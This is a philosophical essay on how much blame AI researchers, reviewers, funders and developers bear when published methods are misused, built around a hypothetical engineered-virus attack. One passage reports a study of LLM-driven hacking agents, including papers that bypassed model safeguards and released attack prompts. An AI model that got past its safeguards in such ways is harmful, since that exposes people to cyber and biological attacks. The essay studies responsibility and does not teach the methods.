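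Few biological AI tools have any safeguards, so most developers in the field probably don't add them. A researcher whose results they use could rightly say that safeguards are the developer's job, but she could not honestly say that she had expected the developer to add them. If she had published instructions that attackers could follow directly, she could not even have hoped for safeguards, since no company would have had a chance to add them.

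### Did she do harm or only allow it?

Many people think it is worse to do harm than to allow it. For instance, pushing a child into a pond is worse than failing to pull one out, although both can be very wrong. A researcher might say that she killed nobody and only allowed others to kill.

Uniacke illustrates allowing harm with a case in which the Gestapo threaten to torture or kill a hostage unless you reveal where a Jewish family is hiding. If you keep silent, you foresee what they will do to the hostage, but you have not given them the means to do it. Publishing a method, by contrast, is a positive act that may supply part of the means. Uniacke therefore treats enabling as a separate problem. In her view, the duty not to do harm includes a strong, though not absolute, duty not to provide others with the means of doing it. Someone who has provided them also has a stronger duty than a bystander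 to try to prevent the harm.

The distinction between doing and allowing may even count against publishing. If the researcher withholds her method, some patients may die of diseases that cheaper models would have helped to cure, but she only allows those deaths. If she publishes, she helps to equip killers, though she doesn't kill anyone herself. Someone who thinks that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and that enabling it is at least partly like doing it, has a reason to withhold the method even if publishing would save slightly more people than misuse would kill. So a researcher who says she "only allowed" the attack is relying on a distinction that might have given her a reason not to publish.

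### Did she intend it or only foresee it?

The researcher meant to help patients, and people ordinarily give intentions a lot of weight when they judge an act. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) describes experiments by Cushman in which people judged an act wrong chiefly to the extent that the person acting wanted harm and believed it would occur, whether or not it did. Because belief matters as well as desire, a researcher who hoped for medicines but fully expected an attack would still face criticism.

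The doctrine of double effect is the most careful attempt to say when good intentions make a difference. It goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who used the distinction between intended and foreseen effects to explain how killing in self-defence could be permissible. The traditional form, as Uniacke sets it out, allows a person to cause a bad effect that would be wrong to intend, on four conditions: the act is not wrong in itself; the person does not intend the bad effect; the good effect does not come about through the bad one; and the good effect is important enough to compensate for the bad.

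Uniacke illustrates this with a driver whose brakes fail on a hill. The driver swerves away from oncoming traffic and some children, towards a single pedestrian. The driver's plan would still succeed if the pedestrian jumped clear, so hitting the pedestrian is not part of it. The driver may swerve, but must sound the horn if that could help. The fourth condition forbids swerving towards a pedestrian to avoid a dog, even though the driver would again not intend to hit the pedestrian.

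The researcher easily meets the first three conditions. Publishing a training method is not wrong in itself, her plan would succeed just as well if nobody attacked anyone, and the medicines would not come from the killings. But almost every researcher who is not working for the attackers also meets these conditions, so the judgment depends on whether the good is in proportion to the risk.

In *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem*, a chapter of the same book, Thomas Douglas gives an example of a well-meaning project that fails this condition. A scientist is considering whether to find out how a flu virus could spread through the air between people. The project has a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives and a 5% chance of leading to an attack that kills 100,000 people. The scientist wants only the vaccine, but on average the project would save 2,500 people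 and kill 5,000.

Douglas mentions that someone who cares about intentions could give the deaths less weight because the scientist doesn't intend them. If unintended deaths counted half as much as lives saved, the 5,000 deaths would count as 2,500 and the project would break even. But it is hard to see why a stranger's death should count for half because the scientist hoped it would not happen. The traditional doctrine does not require this discount. It rules out some acts because of what the person intends, and the rest still need a good enough reason.

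Uniacke doubts that dual-use cases are standard examples of double effect. In the standard cases, the bad effect is direct and almost certain, while misuse is uncertain and depends on someone else. Fuller versions of the doctrine give less weight to a bad effect that is only probable, which makes the research easier to justify. Uniacke also warns against reducing the fourth condition to a sum of harms and benefits, because the doctrine is a test of whether an act is permissible, not whether it is the best available. Even so, a modest benefit may not justify a small chance of a very large number of deaths.

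Bryn Williams-Jones, a bioethicist writing for Impact Ethics in May 2026, focuses on who is in a position to notice a risk, and what they can and will do about it. He criticizes the habit of starting with researchers' intentions, because research moves between fields and countries, and other people combine and adapt it in ways its authors did not plan. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, developers made digital contact-tracing tools to protect public health, but the tools also raised fears of long-term surveillance.

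Williams-Jones is right about prevention. As Kelley argued, meaning well does not reduce a scientist's duty to prevent misuse. But intentions matter more to blame than his approach suggests. If the researcher had published her method to arm the attackers, she would have been their accomplice. She had no such aim, so she was not their accomplice, but she could still have been reckless or negligent.

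## What should a researcher have foreseen?

A researcher who never wanted an attack can still be to blame if she knowingly took an unreasonable risk (recklessness) or missed one she should have noticed (negligence). Heather Douglas takes both definitions from Joel Feinberg.

The risk has to be unreasonable in both cases. Heather Douglas compares two people who speed through a city, one to get an injured person to hospital and the other for fun. Both know that they might hit somebody, but only the one speeding for fun is reckless. Similarly, the researcher in the running case, who realised that her method might help attackers and published it anyway, was reckless only if the benefits she could expect did not justify the risk.

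The difference between recklessness and negligence can be small, as in Heather Douglas's example of a brush fire. The landowner who lit the fire without thinking about how to control it was negligent. Had the landowner realised that it might spread, decided not to care and lit it anyway, the act would have been reckless, though the neighbours would have lost the same barn.

Feinberg lists several ways of being negligent. A person may never think of a risk at all. She may weigh it too hastily, like a researcher who thinks about misuse for thirty seconds on the night of the deadline. She may deliberately ignore its size, like a researcher who avoids asking a colleague who knows about biological weapons because she is afraid of the answer. Or she may weigh it conscientiously but with bad judgement, like a researcher who thinks hard for a week and wrongly decides that nobody would want such a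 weapon. Of these three examples, avoiding the colleague seems the worst, since the researcher must have suspected something to be afraid. It seems harsh to blame a researcher for a week of honest thought, unless she should have known that she was a poor judge of such things and asked somebody else.

### What would a reasonable scientist have noticed?

We usually judge whether a researcher was negligent by asking what a reasonable person in her place would have noticed and done. Heather Douglas thinks this standard may be easier to apply to scientists than to the general public, because scientists work in close communities and routinely discuss what their results could lead to. They also have to argue in their papers that the results matter. If the researcher wrote in her introduction that cheaper training would let small laboratories build their own biological models, she had already noticed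 part of the danger, because cheaper training would help small groups of attackers in the same way.

What colleagues usually notice cannot be the whole standard for what a researcher should have foreseen, because a close community can share a blind spot. Fabio Urbina and his co-authors, the drug designers who reported in 2022 that their AI model could also propose chemical weapons, said that they had never considered such misuse in decades of work. If their colleagues hadn't either, the team did nothing wrong by that standard. But a whole community can be negligent, as the landowners in a dry district would be if they all burned brush without a firebreak.

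A fairer standard is what a competent scientist would have noticed after an hour thinking about how someone could misuse the work. By this standard, Urbina's team was probably somewhat negligent, because they found the danger once a conference invitation prompted them to look for it. In their defence, nobody had trained them to look, and they warned others when they found it. Their warning also raised the standard for other researchers, so a drug designer who built a similar model in 2023 could not reasonably say that nobody had heard of the danger.

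Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, apply a similar standard to civilian AI used in war and other conflicts. They argue that people who help make or supply an AI system are morally responsible for the uses they could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not they foresaw them. Someone who throws a rock at a person's head can't escape blame by refusing to think about where it will land. But suppose a machine kills a stranger if you ever take ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. If you have never heard of the machine, you are not to blame for a death your breathing causes.

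Trusilo and Danks think the military use of civilian AI is much more like the rock. Palantir, which sells software to armed forces, has demonstrated a battlefield assistant that runs on a version of an open language model from EleutherAI, although there is no evidence that EleutherAI designed the model for war. Some military use is legitimate, such as a country defending itself, but Trusilo and Danks expect terrorists and criminals to adapt civilian systems too. They conclude that developers bear some responsibility for such uses, which they can reduce or even remove by taking precautions, such as testing whether a system lets novices do what only experts could do before.

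Trusilo and Danks's standard is right, but their conclusion is so broad that it is hard to use. They say that people could use almost any civilian AI system in a conflict, and that its makers can foresee this. If that is true of nearly every system, it does not help us tell careful people from careless ones. They are also writing mainly about developers, who have a finished system to test. A researcher with only a method has less to go on, and how much less depends on how specific her result is.

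### From general methods to working tools

AI results fall roughly into three grades. The first is a general learning method, which helps people train models of any kind. The second is a method for a sensitive domain, which improves models in a field where misuse could kill many people, such as virology. The third is a working tool that carries out a harmful task, or a recipe that gives the steps for it.

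The method in the running case belongs in the middle grade, because it makes biological design models cheaper to train. The researcher could have foreseen the kind of harm and the kind of people who would want to cause it. She could also have foreseen that a company would first have to build a model, and that attackers would still need a laboratory and skilled people. If the method had made every kind of neural network cheaper to train, she could have foreseen that somebody would misuse it, but not whether they would use it for fraud, spying or an attack with a virus. If she had released a finished program for making viruses more dangerous, she would have known nearly everything except who would use it.

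An example with invented numbers shows how much difference this makes. Suppose researchers publish 10,000 AI papers in a year, and exactly one of them will later supply what some attackers were missing. Suppose also that well-informed people think there is a 50% chance that it is among the 9,900 papers on general methods, a 25% chance that it is among the 95 on methods for sensitive domains, and a 25% chance that it is among the 5 that contain working tools.

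| Grade of result | Papers | Chance that the attackers will need any one of them |
|---|---|---|
| General learning method | 9,900 | 1 in 19,800 |
| Method for a sensitive domain | 95 | 1 in 380 |
| Working tool or recipe | 5 | 1 in 20 |

Half of the danger comes from general methods, but a researcher who publishes one has almost no reason to suspect her own paper. A researcher who publishes a method for a sensitive domain has about 52 times as much reason, and one who publishes a working tool has 990 times as much.

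A researcher could deserve more blame for misuse the closer her result is to a harmful application. If attackers use a general method she published, it is hard to blame her, even though her paper was one of the causes. If her method was for a sensitive domain, she should have checked for dangers before publishing, and may have been negligent if she did not. If she released a working tool, she could hardly have failed to notice what it does, so she was reckless if the risk was unreasonable. She may still have had a good reason to release it. Security researchers, for example, publish attack tools partly so that defenders can test their own systems.

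A result can also become more dangerous after publication. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) points out that a program that uses a language model to attack computers may do more harm as language models improve, even if no one changes the program. Happe and Cito read 54 papers describing such programs, and only two mentioned that better models would make the programs easier to abuse. Anyone who works in AI should expect models to improve, even though no one can predict every future model.

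### Is it enough to know that there will be some misuse somewhere?

Everyone who works in AI knows that somebody will misuse some of it. This knowledge alone does not make it wrong to publish a particular paper, because it applies equally to every paper. If it were enough, the whole field would be to blame for each attack. Similarly, the bartender in Uniacke's example knows that one of her customers will eventually drive drunk, but she is careless only if she keeps serving someone who is already staggering towards a car.

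A low probability of catastrophe does not by itself excuse a researcher who publishes a general method. A 1 in 19,800 chance of contributing to a million deaths comes to about 50 expected deaths, which is too many to ignore. But she knows too little about how the method might be misused to decide which details to leave out or whom to warn. Her only available precaution is to withhold a method that people in hundreds of other fields could use for good.

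A researcher who knows only vaguely that her results could be misused still has a duty to investigate how. Someone who knows there is an unexploded bomb somewhere on a piece of land ought to search the land before letting children play there. Checking would take a few minutes for most AI papers, but a method that improves biological models might require an afternoon and a conversation with an expert.

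Suppose the researcher in the running case never asked an expert about the risk of misuse. If an expert would have warned her that several groups wanted a biological weapon and lacked only a cheap model, and she would have listened, her negligence contributed to the deaths. If the expert would have told her to go ahead, asking would not have saved anyone. She still should have asked, so we could criticise her for carelessness, but it would be unfair to blame her for the attack.

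### What AI researchers worry about

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analyses 4,260 responses to a survey sent in the summer of 2024 to almost 100,000 researchers who had recently published AI papers. The survey included the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Among the 3,718 answers, the most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by "misuse" (9.9%), meaning incorrect or inappropriate use, and misinformation (8.8%). Only 3.4% named existential risk, such as AI escaping control and wiping out humanity. Nearly a quarter of the answers concerned what people do with AI after it leaves the laboratory.

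These worries were mostly vague. Karanam, who read and sorted the answers for *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that few of the people who worried about misuse described a specific case. It was often unclear who they thought would misuse AI, or whether they meant deliberate harm. Most of them apparently foresaw little more than that AI might be misused in some way.

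More than one researcher in ten may have seen malicious use coming. The question allowed only one answer, so someone who worried most about jobs may also have expected terrorists to use AI. When Grace and colleagues gave researchers a list of scenarios in 2023, 73% were seriously concerned about dangerous groups using AI. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so we can't compare the percentages directly. But many researchers probably recognise the danger only when somebody describes it. If so, asking them about it before they publish could do some good.

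In a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, two thirds of the researchers who responded agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects in the world. Many of them may have had companies in mind, so this standard may demand less of researchers than it seems to. O'Donovan and colleagues also see some evidence of a division of moral labour, in which scientists are responsible for research and society for its uses. Fewer than 8% of the people invited started the survey, and those who did may care about responsibility more than their colleagues.

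In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. In 2024, 87% of the researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. A researcher can consistently hold both views, and we can't infer from either whether she saw any danger in her own work.

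### Noticing the danger and doing nothing about it

Happe and Cito looked at what researchers wrote about their own work in 54 papers published between 2023 and 2026. Each paper presented a program in which a language model breaks into computer systems with little or no human help. Such programs are working tools, so the researchers had good reason to think about misuse.

Of the papers, 57% mentioned that people could misuse the program, but only 15% reported a concrete countermeasure, such as restricting access to the program or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. The figure rises to 33% if we include general advice that would help against any attack. Of the 31 papers that mentioned misuse, 15 reported no countermeasure of any kind.

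The researchers took much more care over their own experiments. In 91% of the papers, they described precautions such as running the program in an isolated environment so that it could not accidentally damage anything. Yet half of the papers came with published code or attack prompts that anyone could use. In nine cases, the researchers bypassed a language model's safeguards, and none reported telling the model's developer how.

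Happe and Cito could judge only what the papers contained, and they describe missing countermeasures as gaps in reporting, without accusing the researchers. Some authors may have kept their code private for safety without saying so. If we very generously count all unreleased code and general advice as countermeasures, 70% of the papers include one.

These results matter for blame because an author who has described a danger in print can no longer say that she overlooked it. If the risk was unreasonable and she did nothing to reduce it, she was reckless, not just negligent. This gives researchers a bad incentive to leave misuse out of their papers, since writing about it creates evidence against them. But an author who leaves it out for that reason still knew about the danger.

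### Codes and conference rules

Professional rules are evidence of what a reasonable researcher should do, because they are written before anyone knows which paper will cause harm. Under the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics, members should avoid harm, including unintended harm, starting by considering carefully whom their decisions could affect. The code covers all computing, so it offers little help in judging a particular AI paper.

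AI conferences have asked more specific questions. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, began to require a statement of each paper's broader impact, including possible harms. The next year it replaced the statement with a checklist. Under the checklist's guidelines, authors should point out any direct path from their work to a harmful use, but need not point out that a generic method for training neural networks could help people make faked videos faster. This is close to the distinction between general methods and more specific results. A researcher who published a general method could cite the guidelines in her defence, but the researcher in the running case would have had to ask whether there was a direct path from cheaper biological models to a weapon.

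Computer security conferences now go further. Happe and Cito compare the 2026 rules of six of them, all of which let organisers reject a paper on ethical grounds. USENIX Security, the strictest, requires authors to consider everyone their work could affect, weigh the harms and benefits, and explain why they decided to go ahead. They must also describe what they did to reduce the harms, or list the risks that remain. Two of the conferences require a separate ethics section. Only 37% of the 54 papers had one, but most of the papers came out before the rules did and so did not break them.

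It is less clear that such statements prevent harm. Happe and Cito think authors could satisfy most of the new rules by describing dangers without doing anything about them. They see the same pattern in Ashurst and colleagues' earlier study of NeurIPS impact statements, and conclude that having a norm does not by itself make researchers deal with harm. It is slightly encouraging that 52% of the papers that recognised possible misuse offered at least general advice to defenders or some other countermeasure, compared with 9% of the rest. This does not prove that writing about misuse leads people to act, since careful authors may simply do both. The difference for concrete countermeasures, 23% against 4%, could easily be due to chance.

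A researcher who has filled in a conference's form about harmful uses has not necessarily taken enough care. But if she ticked a box without thinking, she has a much weaker excuse than someone whom nobody asked.

### Can anyone still plead ignorance?

In the late 2010s, PhD students at the Stanford AI Lab wrote that nobody had explicitly taught them to discuss the ethics of their research or given them a reason to. They did not think the field expected all researchers to learn how to prevent misuse. Yet their reading list included a report called *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. A student at that time could easily have learned about the danger but might have had no particular reason to look, so it would be harsh to blame her much for missing it.

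A researcher who publishes in late 2026 has heard many more warnings. In June, the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) presented a study, conducted with MIT researchers, of the views of 272 AI experts. The examples of catastrophe, according to MIT Sloan, included people using AI to hack systems and design biological weapons. In July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement, eventually signed by 1,386 people, asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI research. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands what is at stake, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

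Only some of these warnings are about misuse. The main text of *Pacing the Frontier* concerns AI that improves faster than people can understand or control it, so it would not have made the researcher think of attackers with a virus. But in a comment published with it, the computer scientist Dawn Song writes that AI agents can now find and exploit flaws in real software, and that without safeguards this could enable cyberattacks "at scale". Song's comment gives a researcher who builds hacking agents a clear warning about misuse.

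By 2026, hardly anyone who follows AI research can claim never to have heard that people might use it to cause mass harm. A researcher can still say that she had no reason to think her own method was especially dangerous. General warnings don't refute this, and there are now so many that they may make a specific one harder to notice. What she should have foreseen also depends on her position. A first-year student can reasonably rely on a supervisor to know about such risks, but the head of a laboratory that works on viruses can't reasonably leave this to someone else.

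We also have to judge a researcher by what people knew when she published. If attackers in 2027 use a method she published in 2017, we should not blame her for missing warnings that came out in 2026.

### The danger of hindsight

After an attack, the path from the researcher's paper to the deaths would look obvious. Investigators would trace the attack back to her, whereas she would have had to look ahead along thousands of possible paths, most of which wouldn't lead to an attack. People tend to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once they know it, which psychologists call hindsight bias. A sceptic could argue that we therefore can't trust any judgement that she should have foreseen the attack.

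Hindsight bias is a good reason for caution, but investigators can reduce it. Of the 95 invented papers on methods for sensitive domains, attackers used only one, and afterwards everybody would read that one. Suppose the other 94 authors knew as much as its author and took the same care. If we would not call them negligent, we should not call her negligent either. Investigators could also ask experts to rate the danger of a batch of similar papers without telling them which one the attackers used. They could rely on documents from before the attack, such as warnings in the field, conference rules and the researcher's own emails.

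An attack gives us some evidence about how large the risk was. If experts thought such an attack would happen once in 10,000 years and it happens within two, they were probably wrong. But the researcher did not have that evidence when she decided to publish, so it can't show that she was careless.

Before the attack, the researcher was probably biased toward thinking the danger remote, because she wanted to publish and her career may have depended on it. If we correct for our own hindsight but accept her word that the method seemed harmless at the time, we will excuse her too easily. The best evidence of what she should have foreseen is what well-informed people with nothing to gain were saying about such methods before she published.

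## How do researchers differ from developers and from those who sustain the field?

The warnings about AI-assisted attacks were public, so others in the running case besides the researcher could also have acted on them. The peer reviewer read her paper, the funder read her proposal before she had a result, and the company had both her paper and a finished model it could test. If all of them helped bring about the attack, we need a reason for holding her more responsible than the reviewer, and the company more responsible than her.

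### Taking part in a joint project

The philosopher Christopher Kutz holds that we are accountable for what others do when we "intentionally participate in the wrong they do or harm they cause". Pauer-Studer (2018) explains in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* that, for Kutz, this means each person intends to do her part in something a group is doing together. For example, one friend buys wine and another buys cheese for a picnic they are having together. On this view, people who join a wrongful project in this way are accountable for all of it, even if it would have gone ahead without them.

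Under Kutz's principle, the researcher is not complicit in the attack, because she and the attackers shared no project. Neither are the reviewer, the lecturer, the funder, the enzyme firm or even the company.

The principle is more useful inside the company. Suppose 300 people worked on the model, and releasing it without testing was reckless. An engineer who wrote the billing software may say that she made no difference to the release and had nothing to do with safety. Kutz discusses an engineer who designs control modules for a large firm and has reason to believe that some of them end up in land mines. Kutz counts him as complicit even if he dislikes what the firm does, because he takes part in it by continuing to work with the firm. On this view, the billing engineer shares responsibility for the release if she had similar reason to know about it.

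Kutz's other example is closer to the researcher's case. Miriam, who leans towards pacifism, works in a university laboratory on a technology that armed forces will probably use in weapons. The US Defense Department funds the research. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project the department is funding. But if a medical charity paid for the research in the running case, the larger project was to find medicines more cheaply, and there was nothing wrong with joining it.

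Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz relies too much on psychology, since some people are so good at deceiving themselves that they could easily believe Miriam's story. She would ask instead whether a person's description of their job is coherent, given the rules and aims of the organisation they work for. This test works well for the running case. The billing engineer's job exists because the company sells access to the model, so "I only do billing" leaves out what the bills are for. The researcher, by contrast, can describe her work completely, as developing a cheaper way to train biological models, without mentioning the company.

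Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, widens Kutz's principle to cover anyone who knowingly participates in a collective harm, whether or not they succeed in contributing to it. The wider principle would include an engineer who hated the release but kept working on it. It would not include the reviewer or the enzyme firm, because knowing that AI will do some harm somewhere is not enough.

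Blaming individual engineers is compatible with holding their company legally responsible. Tricia Griffin interviewed more than 40 senior AI developers for a doctoral thesis described in Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*. Griffin would place legal responsibility on companies or their chief executives but expect individual developers to account for their choices. As an example of how rarely this happens, Griffin cites the Dutch child benefit scandal, in which an algorithm rated single mothers and people with foreign-sounding names as more likely to commit fraud. The public debate brought down a government, but Griffin says nobody even considered including the programmers in that debate.

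### Contributing without taking part

Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, define complicity more broadly than Kutz, as a secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. The contribution must be at least potentially causal, but the contributor need not share the wrongdoer's aim. People who plan and carry out a wrong together are more than complicit, and Lepora and Goodin call them co-principals.

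*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their 2013 book, applies this to AI. A researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm contributes to the harm that others later do with it, though she may deserve no blame. Consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are co-principals. By this standard, the researcher in the running case was complicit in the attack, and the enzyme firm was very slightly complicit too.

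Calling someone complicit in this sense is not yet a criticism. The review *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin* explains that Lepora and Goodin set the threshold low so that people will realise early that they have "a case to answer". The answer may be a good one, as it was for Oskar Schindler, who contributed to the German war effort but used his position to save Jews from the Holocaust. *Complicity and Moral Accountability* (Mellema, 2016) uses the word more strictly and holds that doing what makes someone an accomplice is always blameworthy. Most people also hear "complicit" as an accusation, so it is clearer to say that the researcher contributed to the attack and has a case to answer.

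Lepora and Goodin offer a formula for how much blame a contributor deserves:

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R is the person's responsibility for the contribution, which depends on whether she acted voluntarily and knew what she was contributing to. B is how bad the wrong was, C is how much she contributed, and S is how far she shared the wrongdoers' purpose. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint has an R of zero and so deserves no blame, however much the robbers needed him.

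Nobody in the running case except the attackers wanted the attack, so S is zero and only R × B × C is left. Suppose we set B at 1,000 for mass murder and measure R and C from 0 to 1:

| | R | C | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 0.5 | 0.6 | 300 |
| Researcher | 0.1 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Reviewer | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Enzyme firm | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The scores are invented, but they illustrate the effect of multiplying. The researcher has a fifth of the company's R and a third of its C, so the researcher has a fifteenth of its blame. The enzyme firm's blame is too small to be worth raising with the firm.

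To estimate C, Lepora and Goodin ask whether the wrong could have happened without the contribution. A contribution is essential if the wrong depends on it in every similar possible world, and potentially essential if the wrong depends on it along some possible paths but not others. For example, a backup assassin would have been needed if the first had missed. Method A was potentially essential because any three of the five methods were enough. The reviewer's recommendation was hardly even potentially essential if the researcher had already posted her paper online. Lepora and Goodin also consider how close a contribution is to the wrong and whether the person can reverse it. The enzyme firm can cancel its subscription at any time, but the researcher cannot recall her paper.

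A weakness of the formula is that B measures how bad the wrong was rather than how bad anyone could have expected it to be. If the virus had spread further than even the attackers hoped, the reviewer's score would be higher even though she had done nothing different. Replacing B with the harm a contributor should have expected would fix this.

### Duties without blame

In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005) discusses people whom it makes little sense to blame, such as shoppers who buy clothes made in sweatshops. One American retailer, J.C. Penney, bought from more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, and each firm in the supply chain was under pressure from the next to keep its costs down. A shopper who buys a shirt has not mistreated anyone, but Young thinks shoppers are still wrong to say that the sweatshops have nothing to do with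 them.

Young keeps the ordinary model of responsibility, which she calls the liability model, for people such as factory managers who hire thugs to beat workers. She adds a social connection model, under which everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust structure shares a responsibility to change it. This responsibility is forward-looking and carries no blame, and people can meet it only by acting together.

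Young would keep the liability model for an attack with an engineered virus, because it happens once and identifiable people choose to do it. Her social connection model fits the conditions that made the attack easier and will make the next one easier too: developers release biological tools without safeguards, conferences rarely ask anyone independent to check whether a paper's results could be misused, and customers do not ask how a supplier screens its users. The enzyme firm is not to blame for the deaths, but on Young's view it shares a duty to change these practices.

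How much each person must do depends on four things set out in *Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame* (Guljar, 2026). Power is the ability to influence the process, and privilege is how much someone benefits from it. Interest is how much someone stands to gain from change, and is often greatest for the victims. Collective ability is access to a group that can already act together, such as a union or professional association. In the running case, the funder has a lot of power because it can attach conditions to every grant. A single reviewer has little, but reviewers for a large conference already belong to an organisation and could ask it to change its rules. The enzyme firm has hardly any power on its own, but it has some privilege because it gets a cheaper and better model.

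These four considerations can conflict, and Guljar presents them as a guide to judgement rather than a formula. They also work differently from blame. When investigators blame one person for an attack, others may feel relieved, but everyone who can help still has a duty to change the rules. Young warned that people who expect blame point at one another, which is one reason she refused to treat shared responsibility as a weak form of complicity.

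*Why the Social Connection Model Fails* argues that participation in a harmful structure is neither necessary nor sufficient for political responsibility. In the running case, a virologist who has never worked on AI but notices that the new models are dangerous has a duty to say so, which supports the claim that participation isn't necessary. It may not be sufficient either, since a retired lecturer who taught one of the company's engineers twenty years ago may have no useful way to help. Power to prevent harm seems to matter more than having taken part. But when several people could act equally well, participation can help decide who should bear the burden, because it seems fair to first ask those who have benefited.

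In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) applies Young's model to AI and combines it with Karl-Otto Apel's work. Apel held that we all share responsibility for discovering problems, discussing them publicly and making sure somebody is assigned to solve them. Buddeberg includes users and citizens, each according to their power to act, and extends the idea from injustice to physical dangers. She also understands responsibility partly as a duty to give reasons to the people one's actions affect. If the victims' families asked the funder why it had never considered misuse, the funder would owe them an answer even if it had done nothing blameworthy.

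Thomas Douglas argued that, under a division of moral labour, scientists may leave misuse to others only if others are dealing with it, but he did not settle who should arrange that. Apel's point about assigning tasks fills this gap, because he makes everyone responsible for this. For example, a reviewer who notices that her conference has nobody to check papers on biological models should tell the organisers, though she need not become an expert on weapons.

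The philosopher Seumas Miller reaches a similar conclusion about scientists in *Dual Use Science and Technology, Ethics and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2018). He points out that institutions such as universities, firms and armed forces produce dual-use knowledge together, and that its benefits and harms are also collective. He concludes that scientists and others have a moral responsibility to cooperate in reducing the risks, even where they have no legal one. He adds that this will sometimes mean keeping the general public ignorant of a discovery. That usually takes cooperation between laboratories, as it did with the fission papers in 1940.

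### Six roles compared

Kutz, Lepora and Goodin, and Young consider different features of a person's position. The table compares the people in the running case on five such features, assuming that the company sells access to its model but does not let customers download it.

| Role | Does the attack draw on this person's specific contribution? | Foresight | Control over later use | Ease of replacement | Benefit received |
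|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, the attackers used its model | High: it could test the finished model | High: it could screen customers and block requests | Low at first, higher once rivals catch up | Income from every customer |
| Researcher | Yes, the company trained the model with her method | Moderate: the kind of harm, but not who would do it | None after publication | Uncertain: a rival might need weeks or years | Credit and career |
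| Reviewer | No, unless she improved the method | Moderate, but from a few hours' reading | Very little | High | Almost none |
| Lecturer | No, the lectures would help with any model | Very low | None | High | A salary |
| Funder | Partly, if it chose this project for what it would produce | Low to moderate, from the proposal | Some, through conditions on the grant | Varies with its size | Reputation and progress towards its aims |
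| Paying user | No, its money was like any other customer's | Very low | None, except over its own use | High | A useful product |

The researcher differs from the sustainers because the company used something she had added, and used it for what it does. The content of her paper made the model cheap to train. The enzyme firm's money also helped pay for the model, but nothing about that money suited it to biology. The researcher's contribution may still have been replaceable. The company might have used method B instead of A, and then the researcher who published B would have been in her position.

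This difference matters because someone who makes a specific contribution can examine it. The researcher could ask what an attacker might do with her method, show it to an expert, leave out part of it or warn the companies likely to use it. The lecturer could not have taught machine learning in a way that worked only for medicine, so the only certain way to avoid contributing to attacks was to stop teaching.

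Foresight alone does not distinguish researchers from those who sustain the field. A reviewer may have understood the danger as well as the researcher did, since she read the same method. If she saw a serious risk and kept quiet, we can blame her, because she had accepted the task of judging the paper. But if neither of them noticed the risk, the researcher bears more responsibility, having spent a year with the method while the reviewer spent an afternoon.

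The developer has more control over later use than either the researcher or the sustainers. Once the researcher published her method, anybody could use it. The developer decides every day who may use its model and for what, and it learns from what its customers do. If it notices suspicious requests, it can close the account before anyone is hurt. A developer that lets people download the model gives up most of this control, but it does so knowing what the finished model can do, which the researcher could only guess.

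Being hard to replace and benefiting from the field matter for deciding who should do most to prevent the next attack, but they do not make anyone guilty. The company profits from the model and could afford to test it, so it is reasonable to expect more of it than of an unpaid reviewer.

### Cases near the line

People who maintain widely used software libraries are a difficult case because their code is part of the misused system. The company could not have trained its model without some library for building neural networks, but the library does the same job for every model, much as backpropagation does. So maintainers are normally sustainers. But a maintainer who adds a ready-made tool for altering viruses has made a specific contribution and is in the researcher's position for that tool. Maintainers also keep some control, since they decide what goes into the next version, although old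 copies remain in circulation.

A benchmark is a standard test of what AI models can do. Developers train models to do well on such tests, and a set of hard questions about growing viruses shows them exactly which skills their models lack. If the company improved its model by training it on such questions, the attack drew on the benchmark, and the benchmark's maker was a researcher in the sense used here. The maker could also have taken the precaution of keeping the questions private and running the test for developers on request, without making the test less useful as a warning. Someone who publishes a test of general reading comprehension is closer to the library maintainer.

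Programme chairs, who run conferences, set rules for thousands of papers without contributing to any particular one. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) reproduces the NeurIPS checklist with one paper's answers. The checklist includes questions about misuse and suggested remedies, such as restricting access to a model or publishing defences alongside attacks. A chair who drops such questions to save time makes every later paper slightly riskier. It is fair to blame the chair for a careless rule, but not for an attack that followed one of the papers, unless the chair ignored a reviewer's warning about that paper.

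Popularisers can have more influence than they think. Andy Matuschak designs software for reading and learning and does not train AI models. After GPT-4 appeared, he asked in *Ethics of AI-based invention* (Matuschak, 2023) whether it would be wrong to build a reading tool on such a model. A friend told him he was not important enough to speed anything up. He agreed about his direct effect but worried about the indirect ones. Young designers admire his work and might choose careers in AI because of it, other people copy his designs, and the copies attract investors who may not share his scruples. So he decided not to hype his own AI work or uncritically promote anyone else's, and to emphasise the design in his work and play down the AI.

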